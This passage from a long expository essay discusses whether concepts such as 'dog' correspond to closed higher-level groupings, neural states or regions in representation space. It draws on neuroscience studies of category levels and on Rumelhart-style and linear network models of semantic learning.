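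Both groupings are closed, but only the second shows causal emergence. In that system, an example from Rosas and colleagues, the exact next state is random, but the groups always alternate. In the dog and cat system, the law relating the groups is exact but only weakly predictive, and knowing the inner state allows better predictions of what happens next.

Whether a system shows causal emergence depends on the measure used. The original theory, which Hoel and co-workers published in 2013, multiplied the score by log₂ n, so that distinguishing more states raised a level's score. On that measure, the alternating system has 1 bit at both levels and therefore no causal emergence. Hoel now omits the multiplication, partly because it hid cases like this one. The new theory also divides the causal contribution among several levels, whereas the old one selected a single level. It thus rejects Kim's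 exclusion premise without excluding the lower level in favor of the higher one.

A higher level is closed if we can ignore the lower-level detail when predicting or controlling the groups. It shows causal emergence if ignoring that detail gives us stronger causal relationships. Closure is the relevant test for the objection that a higher level cannot have its own laws if the lower level fixes it, because a weak law, such as a 30% chance of switching, can still be exact.

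### Closure and the stratification problem

Closure shows that linked levels need not collapse into one, which resolves that half of the dilemma. In the four-state system, the state determines the group, yet the group-level law holds whichever state the system is in. Anyone with the full table can derive this law, so the higher level is not indispensable, and a follower of Kim can still insist that the states do all the causing. But deriving the law explains why it is true without making it uninformative. According to the law, the difference between states 1 and 2 has no effect on switching, and someone who traced a single run from state to state would not learn that.

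Closure helps less with the other half, which says that separate levels are cut off from each other. Once we know which states belong to which group, lower-level evidence clearly bears on the higher level, since a change in one row was enough to refute the law. But the definition starts from a grouping already chosen, and nothing in the table connects states 1 and 2 with dogs. The groups would be just as closed if we relabeled them "left" and "right".

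Atmanspacher (2007), in *Contextual Emergence from Physics to Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that the lower level alone often cannot determine how its states should be grouped into higher-level ones. Even temperature corresponds to average molecular motion only for very large numbers of molecules in thermal equilibrium, and physicists take the concept of equilibrium from the higher-level theory. Atmanspacher proposes that mental states correspond to groupings of neural states that remain stable as brain activity unfolds. This lets researchers reject unstable groupings, but they still need psychological evidence to determine what the stable ones represent.

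Nobody has shown that the neural states in which a person recognises a dog form a closed grouping, and there are reasons to doubt it. Someone who recognises a poodle may then think about grooming, while someone who recognises a growling guard dog may think about the nearest exit. If we include such thoughts among the groups, "dog" is not closed. It might be closed for a narrower purpose, such as predicting which of three names the person will say. The high category utility of "dog" doesn't show that it is closed, because category utility measures how well the category predicts the features of animals, while closure concerns what follows from a neural state. A person also keeps receiving new input, so the condition would have to hold for each input separately.

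There are also practical difficulties. Rosas and colleagues' theory assumes a limited set of distinct states with stable statistics, and they say that applying it to data from large systems is not straightforward. A vision model's activation vectors hardly ever repeat exactly, so researchers could not fill in a table like the one above by counting.

Real categories are therefore likely to be closed only approximately, if at all. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) measures how far a level falls short with a closure error, which is the distance between two predictions. The first comes from running the detailed system and then grouping the result, and the second from grouping the present state and then applying the higher-level law. A smaller error means a more self-contained level, but the definition doesn't set a threshold for when the higher level is good enough.

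A threshold that suits one purpose may not suit another. After the altered four-state system has run for a long time, knowing the inner state in addition to the present group removes only about 0.015 bits of the nearly 1 bit of uncertainty about the next group. For forecasting, then, the grouping works almost as well as a closed one. But an experimenter who moved the system from state 1 to state 2 would raise the chance of a switch from 0.3 to 0.5, even though the higher-level description would stay the same.

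## Category levels in the human brain

Closure would be hard to test for in a brain, and neuroscientists have looked for things that are easier to measure, such as a neuron that fires for dogs and little else, or a pattern of activity that is much the same for every dog. Either would be evidence that "dog" corresponds to something in the brain. But to ground the statement that someone recognised a dog, the activity would have to occur whenever they recognise one, whatever the dog looks like and whatever they are doing. What they do next would also have to depend on that activity.

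### Neurons that respond to one person or thing

The best-known candidates for single-neuron concepts come from people with epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in a patient's brain for a week or so to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can record individual neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

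In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made any neuron respond, then prepared three to eight different pictures of each person or thing in them for a later session. The patients only had to say whether each picture contained a human face.

In 21 test sessions, the researchers recorded 993 units. Of these, 343 were single neurons, and the rest were mixed signals from several neurons. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and on average they responded to 2.8% of the pictures shown. One unit in the hippocampus fired about five times in response to each picture that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and was almost silent for the other pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures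 of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name.

To test whether a unit followed one person or thing, the researchers measured how well its firing separated pictures of that person or thing from all the other pictures. A score of 1 means that every picture of the person or thing produced more firing than any other picture, and 0.5 is chance. A unit passed if it scored higher than it did for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Fifty-one units passed, with a median score of 0.94: 38 responded to particular people, six to buildings, five to animals (spiders, seals and horses) and two to foods. Eight of the 132 responsive units also responded to the written name of the person or thing and to no other name.

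One recording suggests that a unit's response can depend on what the patient believes an image shows. The unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. But the two buildings look somewhat alike, so this case alone can't show whether the unit responded to the temple because of its appearance or because of the patient's belief.

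Quian Quiroga later named such neurons "concept cells", according to Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain*. They resemble the "grandmother cells" that Jerry Lettvin imagined in the late 1960s, each of which would represent only one person or thing. But Quian Quiroga and colleagues deny that they found grandmother cells. Some units responded to two different people. The patients also saw only a tiny fraction of the things they could recognise, so a unit that seemed to respond only to Aniston might also have responded to something they weren't shown.

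The researchers' other reason is statistical. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. With 94 pictures, there would be less than a 1% chance that any picture showed the one a given neuron responds to. The researchers isolated about 16 single neurons per session, so they should have found a responsive one roughly every six or seven sessions. They found about three per session. Each neuron therefore probably responds to many people and things, even though most produce no response.

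These cells are also doubtful candidates for representing "dog" in particular. Most of them responded to individuals, which are even more specific than a subordinate category such as "poodle", and only five responded to kinds of animal. They started firing about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, whereas people can move their eyes towards a picture of a chosen category within 120 milliseconds. Patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. The cells may therefore help people remember what they have recognised, or connect it with other things they know, more than they help them recognise it.

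### Category levels along the visual pathway

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers much more of the brain in far less detail. It measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity within small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which contains a great many neurons. The response of a brain region is a list with one number per voxel, much like an activation vector. In *Basic Level Category Structure Emerges Gradually across Human Ventral Visual Cortex*, Iordan, Greene and colleagues (2015) used such lists to investigate which level of a taxonomy the brain's activity follows most closely.

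In the first experiment, ten people looked at photographs of dogs, flowers, planes and shoes. Each basic category had eight subordinate ones, such as pugs and Chihuahuas, and the two superordinate categories were "natural" and "man-made". Each block showed eight photographs from one subordinate category. Participants pressed a button when a picture was repeated, so they did not have to categorise anything. A separate group had confirmed that people were fastest to verify the basic-level names.

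The researchers measured how well the activity separated the categories at each level with a quantity they called the category boundary effect:

boundary effect = average correlation within categories − average correlation between categories

For example, if the patterns for two blocks of dogs correlate at 0.5 on average, and the patterns for a block of dogs and blocks of the other basic categories correlate at 0.1 on average, the effect for "dog" is 0.4. This difference quantifies Rosch's idea that the members of a good category resemble one another and differ from everything else.

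In V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, the effect tended to be larger for subordinate categories than for basic ones. This advantage disappeared in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a later area that responds strongly to objects. There the effect was slightly larger for basic categories than for subordinate ones, though not significantly (p = 0.07), and clearly larger than for superordinate ones. Measurements of the colours and edges in the photographs showed an advantage for the subordinate level, as in V1, so simple similarities between the pictures do not explain the LOC result.

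Iordan and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify categories from the activity. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time at the subordinate level, 25% at the basic level and 50% at the superordinate level, so they rescaled each accuracy x using the chance level c:

score = (x − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 62.5% accuracy at the basic level and 75% at the superordinate level. In LOC, the score was reliably higher for the basic level than for either of the other levels.

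The low superordinate score probably means that dogs and flowers do not form one compact group. The information was present, because telling dogs, flowers, planes and shoes apart is enough to tell natural things from man-made ones. The classifier had only three blocks from which to learn each category, which is a poor sample of everything natural. "Natural" is also far broader than "animal", so this experiment provides little evidence about whether LOC favours "dog" over "animal".

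The second experiment used narrower superordinate categories. Seventeen people saw vehicles, furniture and musical instruments, divided into nine basic categories such as cars, chairs and pianos, against meaningless backgrounds. The subordinate level again had a clear advantage in V1 but not in LOC, where it matched the basic level. But the researchers had removed the nine subordinate categories, out of 36, for which people showed the weakest preference for the basic level. The results therefore apply to things like ordinary chairs and may not apply to exceptions like penguins.

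These experiments suggest that the visual system gradually groups objects in a way that suits the basic level, which fits the view that basic categories follow clusters of features. The grouping need not come from language. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026) found categorical structure in high-level visual cortex in scans of more than 100 infants, long before children can name anything.

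### "Bird" and "robin"

Every dog in a photograph belongs to some breed or mixture of breeds. In Iordan and colleagues' data, "dog" therefore appeared only in how the patterns for the breeds grouped together. Bauer and Just (2017), in *A brain-based account of "basic-level" concepts*, directly compared the representation of a concept such as "bird" with that of a subordinate concept such as "robin". They applied machine learning to fMRI data to work out what kind of information each representation contained.

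The brain pattern for "robin" mostly involved areas concerned with perception. The pattern for "bird" was more widespread and also involved areas concerned with language and with combining different kinds of information. It resembled the pattern for "robin", a typical bird, but not the pattern for "woodpecker", a less typical one.

This last finding complicates the search for a single state. If the pattern for "bird" is unlike the pattern for "woodpecker", then the patterns for different birds do not all contain the "bird" pattern. A person can still recognise a woodpecker as a bird, so either the "bird" pattern occurs in addition to the "woodpecker" pattern, or the brain can classify something as a bird without the "bird" pattern.

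Studies conflict on which category level the brain distinguishes first. Dehaqani, Vahabie and Esteky (2016) recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual pathway, and found that they represented middle-level categories such as human faces earlier than broader or narrower ones. Assadollahi and Rockstroh (2005), in *Neuromagnetic brain responses to words from semantic sub- and supercategories*, found that the broad distinction came first. They showed 360 written words to 23 people and recorded their brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that the activity produces. Activity 100 to 150 milliseconds after a word appeared distinguished animals from plants, and activity after 300 to 550 milliseconds distinguished narrower groups.

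Part of the conflict may come from terminology. Assadollahi and Rockstroh's "sub-ordinate" categories included birds, fish and trees, which were basic categories for the students in Rosch and colleagues' experiments. The two studies also differed in species, materials and method. *Beyond concreteness* (2025) nevertheless says the evidence shows that basic-level distinctions emerge earliest, which seems too confident.

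### The same categories in two tasks

In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* (2025), Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi changed the task but kept the categories the same. Twenty students saw photographs of birds, other animals and vehicles for 150 milliseconds each. In half of the blocks they said whether the picture contained an animal, and in the other half whether it contained a bird. No photograph appeared twice, so the researchers compared responses to different pictures from the same categories.

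The students were faster and more accurate in the animal task. In the bird task, they took about 100 milliseconds longer to respond to animals that weren't birds, which they had to reject. They responded to vehicles equally fast in both tasks, but made fewer mistakes with them in the bird task. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. The fit suggested that, in the bird task, evidence built up more slowly for the other animals and faster for vehicles. This makes sense, because it is harder to tell a dog from a bird than a vehicle from a bird.

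The researchers recorded the students' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), using 64 electrodes on the scalp. EEG locates activity much less precisely than fMRI, but it can track changes from one millisecond to the next. After excluding three students with noisy recordings, the researchers trained classifiers to tell two categories apart at each moment, separately for each task. They compared the results with those of classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

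| Pair of categories | Animal task | Bird task |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and other animals | No need to separate them; barely decodable, at about 360 ms | Must separate them; decodable from about 140 ms |
| Other animals and vehicles | Must separate them; decodable from about 120 ms | No need to separate them; decodable from about 120 ms |
| Birds and vehicles | Must separate them; decodable from about 130–150 ms | Must separate them; decodable from about 130–150 ms |

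For birds and other animals, the difference between the tasks was reliable from about 245 milliseconds onward. A second analysis, which measured the distance between the average responses to each category, gave a similar result, and the tasks differed from 275 milliseconds onward. In the animal task, responses to birds and other animals were closer to each other than to responses to vehicles. In the bird task, the three categories were about equally far apart.

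Poncet and colleagues attribute the later difference to signals that return from higher visual areas to earlier ones. They estimated that the extra activity came from LOC and several areas before it, though locating activity from the scalp is approximate. Birds and other animals required different answers only in the bird task, so they also had to consider whether the classifier had only detected the difference between preparing to answer "yes" and "no". Frequency was another possible explanation, because the brain can respond differently to rarer things, and birds were twice as common as other animals in the bird task but equally common in the animal task.

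The comparison between other animals and vehicles helps rule out both explanations. The two categories required different answers, and appeared at different rates, only in the animal task. If either difference had been responsible, a classifier should have told the categories apart more easily in that task, but it did not. This control is good but not perfect, because animals and vehicles look so different that the classifier may gain little from any additional signal about the answer.

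### One neural state per concept?

In the EEG results, the separation between birds and other animals depended on the question people were trying to answer. A researcher who recorded only the animal task might have concluded that the brain hardly distinguishes the two. This dependence on the task makes it harder to ground a concept in the simplest way, by finding a single neural state that occurs every time a person applies it.

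However, a person who only has to detect animals may not recognise a bird as a bird. If so, the correct concept-level description also changes between tasks, from "she recognised an animal" to "she recognised a bird", and we should expect a neural difference. The students' answers in the animal task don't show whether they noticed which animals were birds. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the view that merely seeing a bird always puts the brain in the same "bird" state, but weaker evidence against the view that recognising a bird does.

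Earlier studies that Poncet and colleagues review also give conflicting results about how much the task matters. In one fMRI experiment, people saw the same eight categories of object in six tasks. In higher visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, a classifier distinguished the categories better within a task than across tasks, so the patterns it had learned were partly specific to the task. In early visual cortex, it did equally well in both cases. But an MEG study found that animate and inanimate things were just as easy to decode when people were sorting letters as when they were sorting the things themselves. A coarse distinction may stay stable across tasks even if finer distinctions in the same brain activity change.

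The task can even reverse which category level people answer questions about faster. In *The Anticipatory and Task-Driven Nature of Visual Perception*, 25 people answered basic-level questions in 556 milliseconds on average and superordinate questions in 609, the opposite of what Poncet and colleagues found. The paper also used fMRI to compare the overall strength of brain responses to the two kinds of question and found no difference.

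A concept could still correspond to a group of states instead of a single one. The brain's response to a picture seems to depend on the picture and the task, so a grouping that is closed while someone looks for birds may not be closed while they look for animals. Anyone who proposes such a grouping for "bird" would therefore have to say which tasks it covers.

### Categories as regions in a space

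Alternatively, the brain may have no category states, and its activity may follow many continuous dimensions, such as how large, curved or animate a thing is. A category would then be a region of the space these dimensions define. Dogs would lie close together because they have similar values on most dimensions, and a task could stretch the space along the dimensions that matter for it.

A true category code is hard to distinguish from a combination of responses to continuous properties, because those properties vary together. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a 2024 review, lists category, animacy, size, texture, shape and colour among the properties that researchers have used to explain how the visual cortex is organised. The areas that respond to faces also respond to animate things, warm colours, curved shapes and the centre of the visual field. The areas that respond to scenes respond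 more to inanimate things, straight edges and the edges of the visual field. An area that seems to be for faces could therefore be one where responses to several continuous properties coincide.

*Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2018) shows how categories could emerge from such a space. Three people watched hours of video in a scanner, and a vision model processed the same video. For each voxel, the researchers learned a weighted sum of the model's activations that predicted the voxel's response. On new video, the predicted and actual responses correlated at about 0.4 on average. They then used these sums to predict the brain's responses to 64,000 photographs from 80 categories, far more than anyone could show a person in a scanner.

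No category was confined to a single region. The predicted patterns formed three large clusters: living things, other objects, and scenes. Categories with similar meanings tended to have similar patterns. Features from the middle layers of the model produced the clearest clusters. But these patterns were predicted rather than recorded, and engineers usually train such models to sort pictures into categories, so training may have already adapted the features to separate the categories.

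Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) apply a similar idea to word meanings in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*. They object that the features in traditional theories of concepts are often complicated concepts themselves. "Has fur", for instance, hardly explains "dog" until someone explains "fur". They instead propose about 65 attributes based on kinds of experience.

Data like Iordan and colleagues' can't show whether a brain area represents categories or dimensions. Suppose an area responds only to position on one scale, with three dogs at 1, 2 and 3 and three planes at 8, 9 and 10. The average distance is about 1.3 between two dogs and 7 between a dog and a plane. This looks like a sharp category boundary, although the area has no category code. To test for one, researchers would need things that fall between 3 and 8. If activity changed steadily across that gap,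 a dimension would explain it, but a sudden jump would suggest a category. There is almost nothing between dogs, flowers, planes and shoes, so researchers can't use them for this test.

Some evidence suggests that categories help explain brain activity. Jozwik et al. (2023) compared features from deep networks with features that people can name, including object parts and basic categories. The network features better explained activity in lower visual areas, beginning 66 milliseconds after an object appeared. The nameable features better explained activity in higher areas, beginning at 146 milliseconds, and parts and basic categories accounted for most of this advantage. Basic categories therefore explained some activity that those network features did not, but a richer set of dimensions might explain it too.

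### From decoding to behaviour

The bird task also shows that an observer can decode information the person doesn't need. Students in that task had to give the same answer to a dog and a truck, yet the classifier distinguished animals from vehicles as well as it did in the animal task. The researchers also trained a classifier at one moment and tested it at others. A classifier trained early could still distinguish animals from vehicles later in the animal task, but it worked for a shorter time in the bird task. The brain may keep a distinction for longer when it is useful, although the classifier's accuracy at any one moment would not reveal this.

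The times at which categories become decodable can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Poncet and colleagues note that in earlier MEG and EEG studies, where people didn't have to categorise what they saw, decoding peaked at about the same time for broad and narrow categories. But in rapid tasks, people are consistently faster to detect an animal than a bird. This difference may come from the decision rather than from when the visual system distinguishes the categories, or it may appear only when people actively sort the pictures. In the human vision study that Hu and colleagues cite, only some decodable representations predicted how people categorised objects, which suggests that the location of the information also matters.

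Some neural measurements predict behaviour. In MEG studies, a classifier separated brain responses to animate and inanimate things, and people took longer to categorise things whose responses were closer to the classifier's boundary. We would expect this if the brain used similar information to make its decision, but the relation is a correlation, and these studies tested only a superordinate distinction.

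Brain damage provides evidence about causes. *Understanding What We See* describes patients who lost tissue in the anterior and medial part of the temporal lobe, for example after a viral infection, and whose knowledge of living things suffered much more than their knowledge of other things. It also reports that this area is more active in healthy people when they deal with living things. So the area seems to contribute to knowledge of living things. But living things may simply be harder to tell apart, so these findings don't show that the area contains a category "living thing". They also provide no specific evidence about the category "dog".

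### Do concepts correspond to neural kinds?

The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi thinks that much of this research could not, in principle, find concepts in the brain, because it investigates something else. In *Concepts*, Khalidi (2023) distinguishes five questions: what sort of thing a concept is, what makes it a concept of apples rather than oranges, how people acquire it, what it takes to have it, and what happens when someone uses it on a particular occasion. Imaging experiments mostly address the last question, so they may not answer the others.

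Khalidi gives examples of how hard even the last question is. In one experiment, people read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" in a scanner. Each word activated areas overlapping or next to those that control the tongue, fingers or feet. But people who read "kick" may also think about other things. In a later experiment, researchers told participants to "think deeply" about a word for several seconds before judging whether it applied to a picture. They meant this to isolate the concept, but Khalidi replies that if concepts are for categorising things, the judgement may be the better measure.

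Khalidi also doubts that concepts are just combinations of sensory experiences. The brain might represent "red and round" by combining two perceptual patterns, but that does not explain how someone represents "if it is red, it is probably ripe".

In The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Ontology*, Khalidi assigns three theories of concepts to Marr's three levels. The theory that concepts consist of reactivated perception and movement belongs to the implementation level. The theory that people compare things with a prototype, a summary of a category's typical features, belongs to the algorithmic level. The theory that concepts are parts of larger explanatory beliefs belongs to the computational level. Khalidi concludes that these theories describe three different kinds of thing, and uses the word "concept" only for the third. For example, young children may recognise the movements typical of living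 things, and so have a prototype, years before they have the concept "alive".

In The Brains Blog's *Concepts*, the philosopher Joe McCaffrey objects that different levels need not mean different kinds. If activity in the motor cortex is part of understanding "kick", it must also play the right role in the person's thinking. For example, it should occur whether they see a horse or a human kick. McCaffrey expects a successful theory of concepts to have a description at every one of Marr's levels. He seems right about Marr's scheme, since Marr meant the levels to describe a single system. Khalidi also needs to claim that the theories explain different things, which is more plausible for a child's grasp of "alive" than for an adult's recognition of a poodle.

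Khalidi argues that different brain regions become active when people use the same concept in different tasks, so the concept does not correspond to a neural kind. McCaffrey replies that the tasks may not all measure the same thing, and that different tissue might still be in the same type of state when described at another level of detail. Khalidi answers that tasks about kicking plainly share the concept "kick", and that this shared element does not seem to appear at the neural level.

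Variation between regions can't settle this on its own. A Hopfield network's next state depends on how much its current state overlaps with each stored memory, regardless of which units produce the overlap. Similarly, a neural kind could be a relation between patterns rather than a fixed pattern in a fixed place. But McCaffrey would have to describe the type in neural terms. If its instances share only the fact that the person is thinking about kicking, the type explains no more than Oppenheim and Putnam's "Tran" did.

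One possible description of that sort is the distance of a neural response from a category boundary. Different patterns can lie at the same distance, and the distance predicts how quickly people respond, at least for animate and inanimate things. To support McCaffrey's suggestion for "dog", researchers would need to show that a boundary found in one task also predicted people's responses in others, including tasks that activated different regions. If they had to fit a new boundary for every task, Khalidi's view would look stronger.

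## How a trained network comes to favour some category levels

Neuroscientists can measure how well brain activity separates dogs from birds, but they can't follow the years of learning that produced the separation. Modellers can follow every weight in a small artificial network throughout training. Psychologists have used one such network to explain why people prefer "dog" to both "animal" and "poodle", and why this preference sometimes reverses. Nothing in the network marks any level as basic, so if the explanation works, a mechanism can account for a concept-level pattern without having a part that corresponds to it.

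### Rumelhart's network

The psychologist David Rumelhart introduced the network in 1990. In *Semantics Without Categorization*, Rogers and McClelland describe a larger, five-layer version that learns facts about 21 kinds of plant and animal. Each unit in the Item layer stands for one kind, such as the canary, and each unit in the Relation layer for a type of question, such as what the thing can do or what parts it has. The Item layer feeds a Representation layer. The Representation and Relation layers both feed a Hidden layer, which feeds an Attribute layer with one unit for each possible answer. To ask what a canary can do, a modeller switches on the "canary" and "can" units. The correct answers are "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Names such as "bird" and "animal" are also attributes.

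Each unit after the input layers adds a constant of −2 to the signals it receives from other units. Its activation is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is that total. With no incoming signals, the activation is about 0.12, so the unit stays nearly off.

The weights start small and random, so at first every item produces almost the same pattern. After each question, training changes every weight slightly to reduce the sum of the squared errors. Changes that help with one item but hurt others soon cancel out, while changes that help with many items accumulate. The network therefore learns what large groups have in common before it learns what distinguishes their members. Its patterns for plants and animals separate first, then those for birds and fish, and finally those for individual kinds. The order is the same when modellers leave the names out of the training.

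After training, similar things have similar patterns in the Representation layer, so the birds form a tight cluster inside a looser cluster of animals. Rogers and McClelland say that no unit or weight inside the network corresponds to a category, because every weight contributes to the pattern for every item. A category is only a region where the patterns for several items lie close together. The network can still learn a name that cuts across these regions, such as "pet", which applies to the canary, the dog and the cat.

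The Relation units also change how similar the Hidden layer's patterns for two things are. The plants in the training data can only grow, so the network gives them nearly identical patterns when the question is what they can do, and patterns that are further apart when the question is what they look like. This resembles the EEG experiment in which brain responses to birds and other animals separated more clearly when people had to tell them apart.

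### Why the middle name comes first

Rogers and McClelland argue that children start naming things only after they can distinguish groups such as birds and fish. This would explain why "animal" is not the easiest name to learn, even if the network separates plants from animals first.

Suppose the network already has different patterns for dogs and birds, but still has very similar patterns for a poodle and a terrier, and for a robin and a canary. Each name occurs four times in a round of training. Learning a name for one animal carries over strongly to the animal with a similar pattern and weakly to the other two.

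- "Animal" occurs once with each of the four. The poodle benefits strongly from two of these lessons, its own and the terrier's.
- "Dog" occurs twice with the poodle and twice with the terrier. The poodle benefits strongly from all four.
- "Poodle" occurs four times with the poodle, but each lesson also pushes the terrier towards the same name, and further training has to undo this.

"Dog" is therefore the easiest of the three to learn. The advantage lasts into adulthood, because dogs still form a tight cluster well separated from other animals.

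The example assumes that every word occurs equally often, so the poodle is paired with "dog" twice in each round and with "animal" only once. If the poodle were paired with both names equally often, the network would get as many strong lessons in calling it "animal" as in calling it "dog", plus some weak help from the birds, and the argument would no longer favour "dog". The assumption isn't unreasonable, since Rosch and colleagues' word counts showed that basic words don't simply occur more often overall. But the example doesn't show that the shape of the clusters alone is enough to favour "dog".

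The claim about children is also disputed. Rogers and McClelland cite studies in which infants distinguish animals from manufactured objects before they distinguish birds from fish. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (Wang and Cottrell, 2015) cites studies that found the opposite order. In one, three-month-olds could tell tables from chairs but did not respond to the difference between furniture and vehicles.

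### Why the preference reverses

Semantic dementia is a brain disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. Patients may be unable to tell a robin from a canary while still knowing that both are birds, and later they lose the category "bird" too. This is further evidence that people don't always reach the basic category first.

The size of the regions may explain why damage removes specific names before general ones. Suppose the network's patterns lie along a line, with the poodle at 0, the terrier at 1, the robin at 4, the canary at 5 and the nearest plant at 12, and each name applies up to the midpoint between the last thing it covers and the next thing it doesn't. Then "poodle" applies up to 0.5, "dog" up to 2.5 and "animal" up to 8.5. If damage moves the poodle's pattern to 1, the network loses "poodle" but keeps "dog". If damage moves it to 3,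 the network also loses "dog" but keeps "animal".

Rogers and McClelland simulated the disease by adding random noise to the Representation layer. With no noise, the basic name was the most active of the three. As the noise increased, the basic name lost activation faster than the superordinate name and eventually fell below it. Data from eight patients showed a similar crossover as the disease became more severe.

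The five-layer network calculates its answer in a single pass, so it can't explain response times. Rogers and Patterson used a related model for these, in which a shared group of semantic units connects pictures with words, and the pattern in those units settles over many small steps. As the pattern moves towards the one for a poodle, it reaches the large animal region before the smaller dog region, so "animal" starts to activate first. Near the dog region, "dog" gains activation faster and reaches the response threshold first. But someone who has to answer before either name reaches the threshold can only guess from the activation so far, which favours "animal".

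The model therefore predicts that healthy people will also do better with "animal" than with "dog" if they have to answer unusually fast. Rogers and Patterson (2007) tested this in the last of three experiments in *Object categorization*. A conference poster by Rogers, Watling and colleagues, *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, appears to describe the same work in more detail. Participants read a word such as "kingfisher", "bird" or "animal" for one second, then saw a picture and judged whether the word matched it.

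| Participants | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | As fast as possible while staying accurate | Fastest and most accurate for basic names |
| Patients with mild dementia | No time pressure | Better with basic names than general ones |
| Patients with severe dementia | No time pressure | Better with general names than basic ones |
| Healthy people | Their own usual time for basic names | Better with basic names |
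| Healthy people | 250 ms less than that | No advantage for basic names |
| Healthy people | 400 ms less than that | Better with general names |

To control the timing, the experimenters played four evenly spaced beeps, told participants to answer exactly on the last one, and varied how long before it the picture appeared. The same people saw the same materials as in the untimed version, so the deadline is the most likely cause of the reversal. The evidence from patients is weaker. The poster reports nine patients, six with severe dementia and only two with mild dementia.

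Macé and colleagues showed that part of the "animal" advantage in very fast tasks comes from having to reject similar things. But *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* reports a superordinate-level advantage in a two-choice task that controlled for the similarity of the categories, so similarity is unlikely to be the only cause.

Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, explain the same results without a network. Their model scores a way of grouping things by how much it shortens a description of the similarities among them. A good grouping makes many statements about which pairs are more alike unnecessary and needs few corrections. They report that the model predicts both the usual basic-level advantage and its two reversals. As they acknowledge, their account is at Marr's computational level, so it need not conflict with the network. But it shows that the results don't require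 every assumption in the network. The network theory has the advantage that it predicted the reversal in healthy people before anyone tested it, while Close and Pothos fitted their account to known results.

### Learning one distinction at a time

The simulations don't explain exactly why broad distinctions come first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived the order mathematically for a simpler network with one hidden layer and no curved function. Its output is

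ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x identifies the item, W₁ contains the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. A network with no hidden layer could compute the same outputs, but it would learn them differently.

They first break the training data down into modes. Each mode links a distinction among items, such as animals versus vehicles, to the features that go with it. Its singular value, s, measures how much of the data it accounts for. If a is the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far, then

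τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Learning is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little remains to be learned. The factor a appears because a signal has to pass through two sets of weights, and each set improves only as fast as the other lets the signal through. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

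where a₀ is the starting strength. If a mode starts at a small strength ε, the time it takes to come within ε of s is about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the time a mode takes to develop is roughly proportional to 1/s. In a network with no hidden layer, that time is τ ln(s/ε), so all the modes develop at nearly the same time.

We can work this out for the invented world of eight kinds, in which category utility favoured the basic level. We measure the similarity of two kinds by the number of features they share. A kind shares five with itself, four with the other member of its basic category, one with each of the other two members of its superordinate category, and none with the rest. To find s² for a distinction, we take one kind, add its similarities to every kind on its own side, including itself, and subtract its similarities to every kind on the other side.

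| Distinction | s² | s | Relative time (1/s) | Amount learned when the first is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals from vehicles | 5 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 11 | 3.32 | 1 | 50% |
| Dogs from birds, or cars from boats | 5 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 7 | 2.65 | 1.25 | 20% |
| One breed of dog from the other | 5 − 4 = 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 1% |

The last column assumes a starting strength of 0.001. There is also a mode for the average of all eight kinds, with the same singular value as the first distinction.

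Suppose the network has learned only this average and the difference between animals and vehicles. Its output for "barks" is then 0.5 for every animal, because half of the animals bark. It therefore partly attributes barking to birds, although no training example did so. When it later learns to separate dogs from birds, the output rises to 1 for dogs and falls to 0 for birds. Saxe and colleagues compare this temporary error with young children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. They prove that a network with no hidden layer never makes this kind of error.

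### Coherence and the missing basic level

"Dog" is a more natural category than "red things that cannot swim", and psychologists have tried to explain why by saying that a good category is a group of things with many features in common. But to find the group we need to know which features matter, and to find the features we need to know what is in the group. The network learns both together. For separate categories hidden among irrelevant items and features, Saxe and colleagues measure how easy a category is to learn by its coherence:

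C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × (KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f))

Here Kₒ is the number of objects in the category and K_f is the number of its characteristic features, out of Nₒ objects and N_f features in total. Members have each characteristic feature with probability p, and the background probability is q. If the coherence C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. Suppose there are 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, so that the first bracket equals 1. The network can learn a category with 40 objects and 40 features, which has a coherence of about 1.26. It cannot learn one with 30 objects and the same 40 features, because the coherence falls to 0.95.

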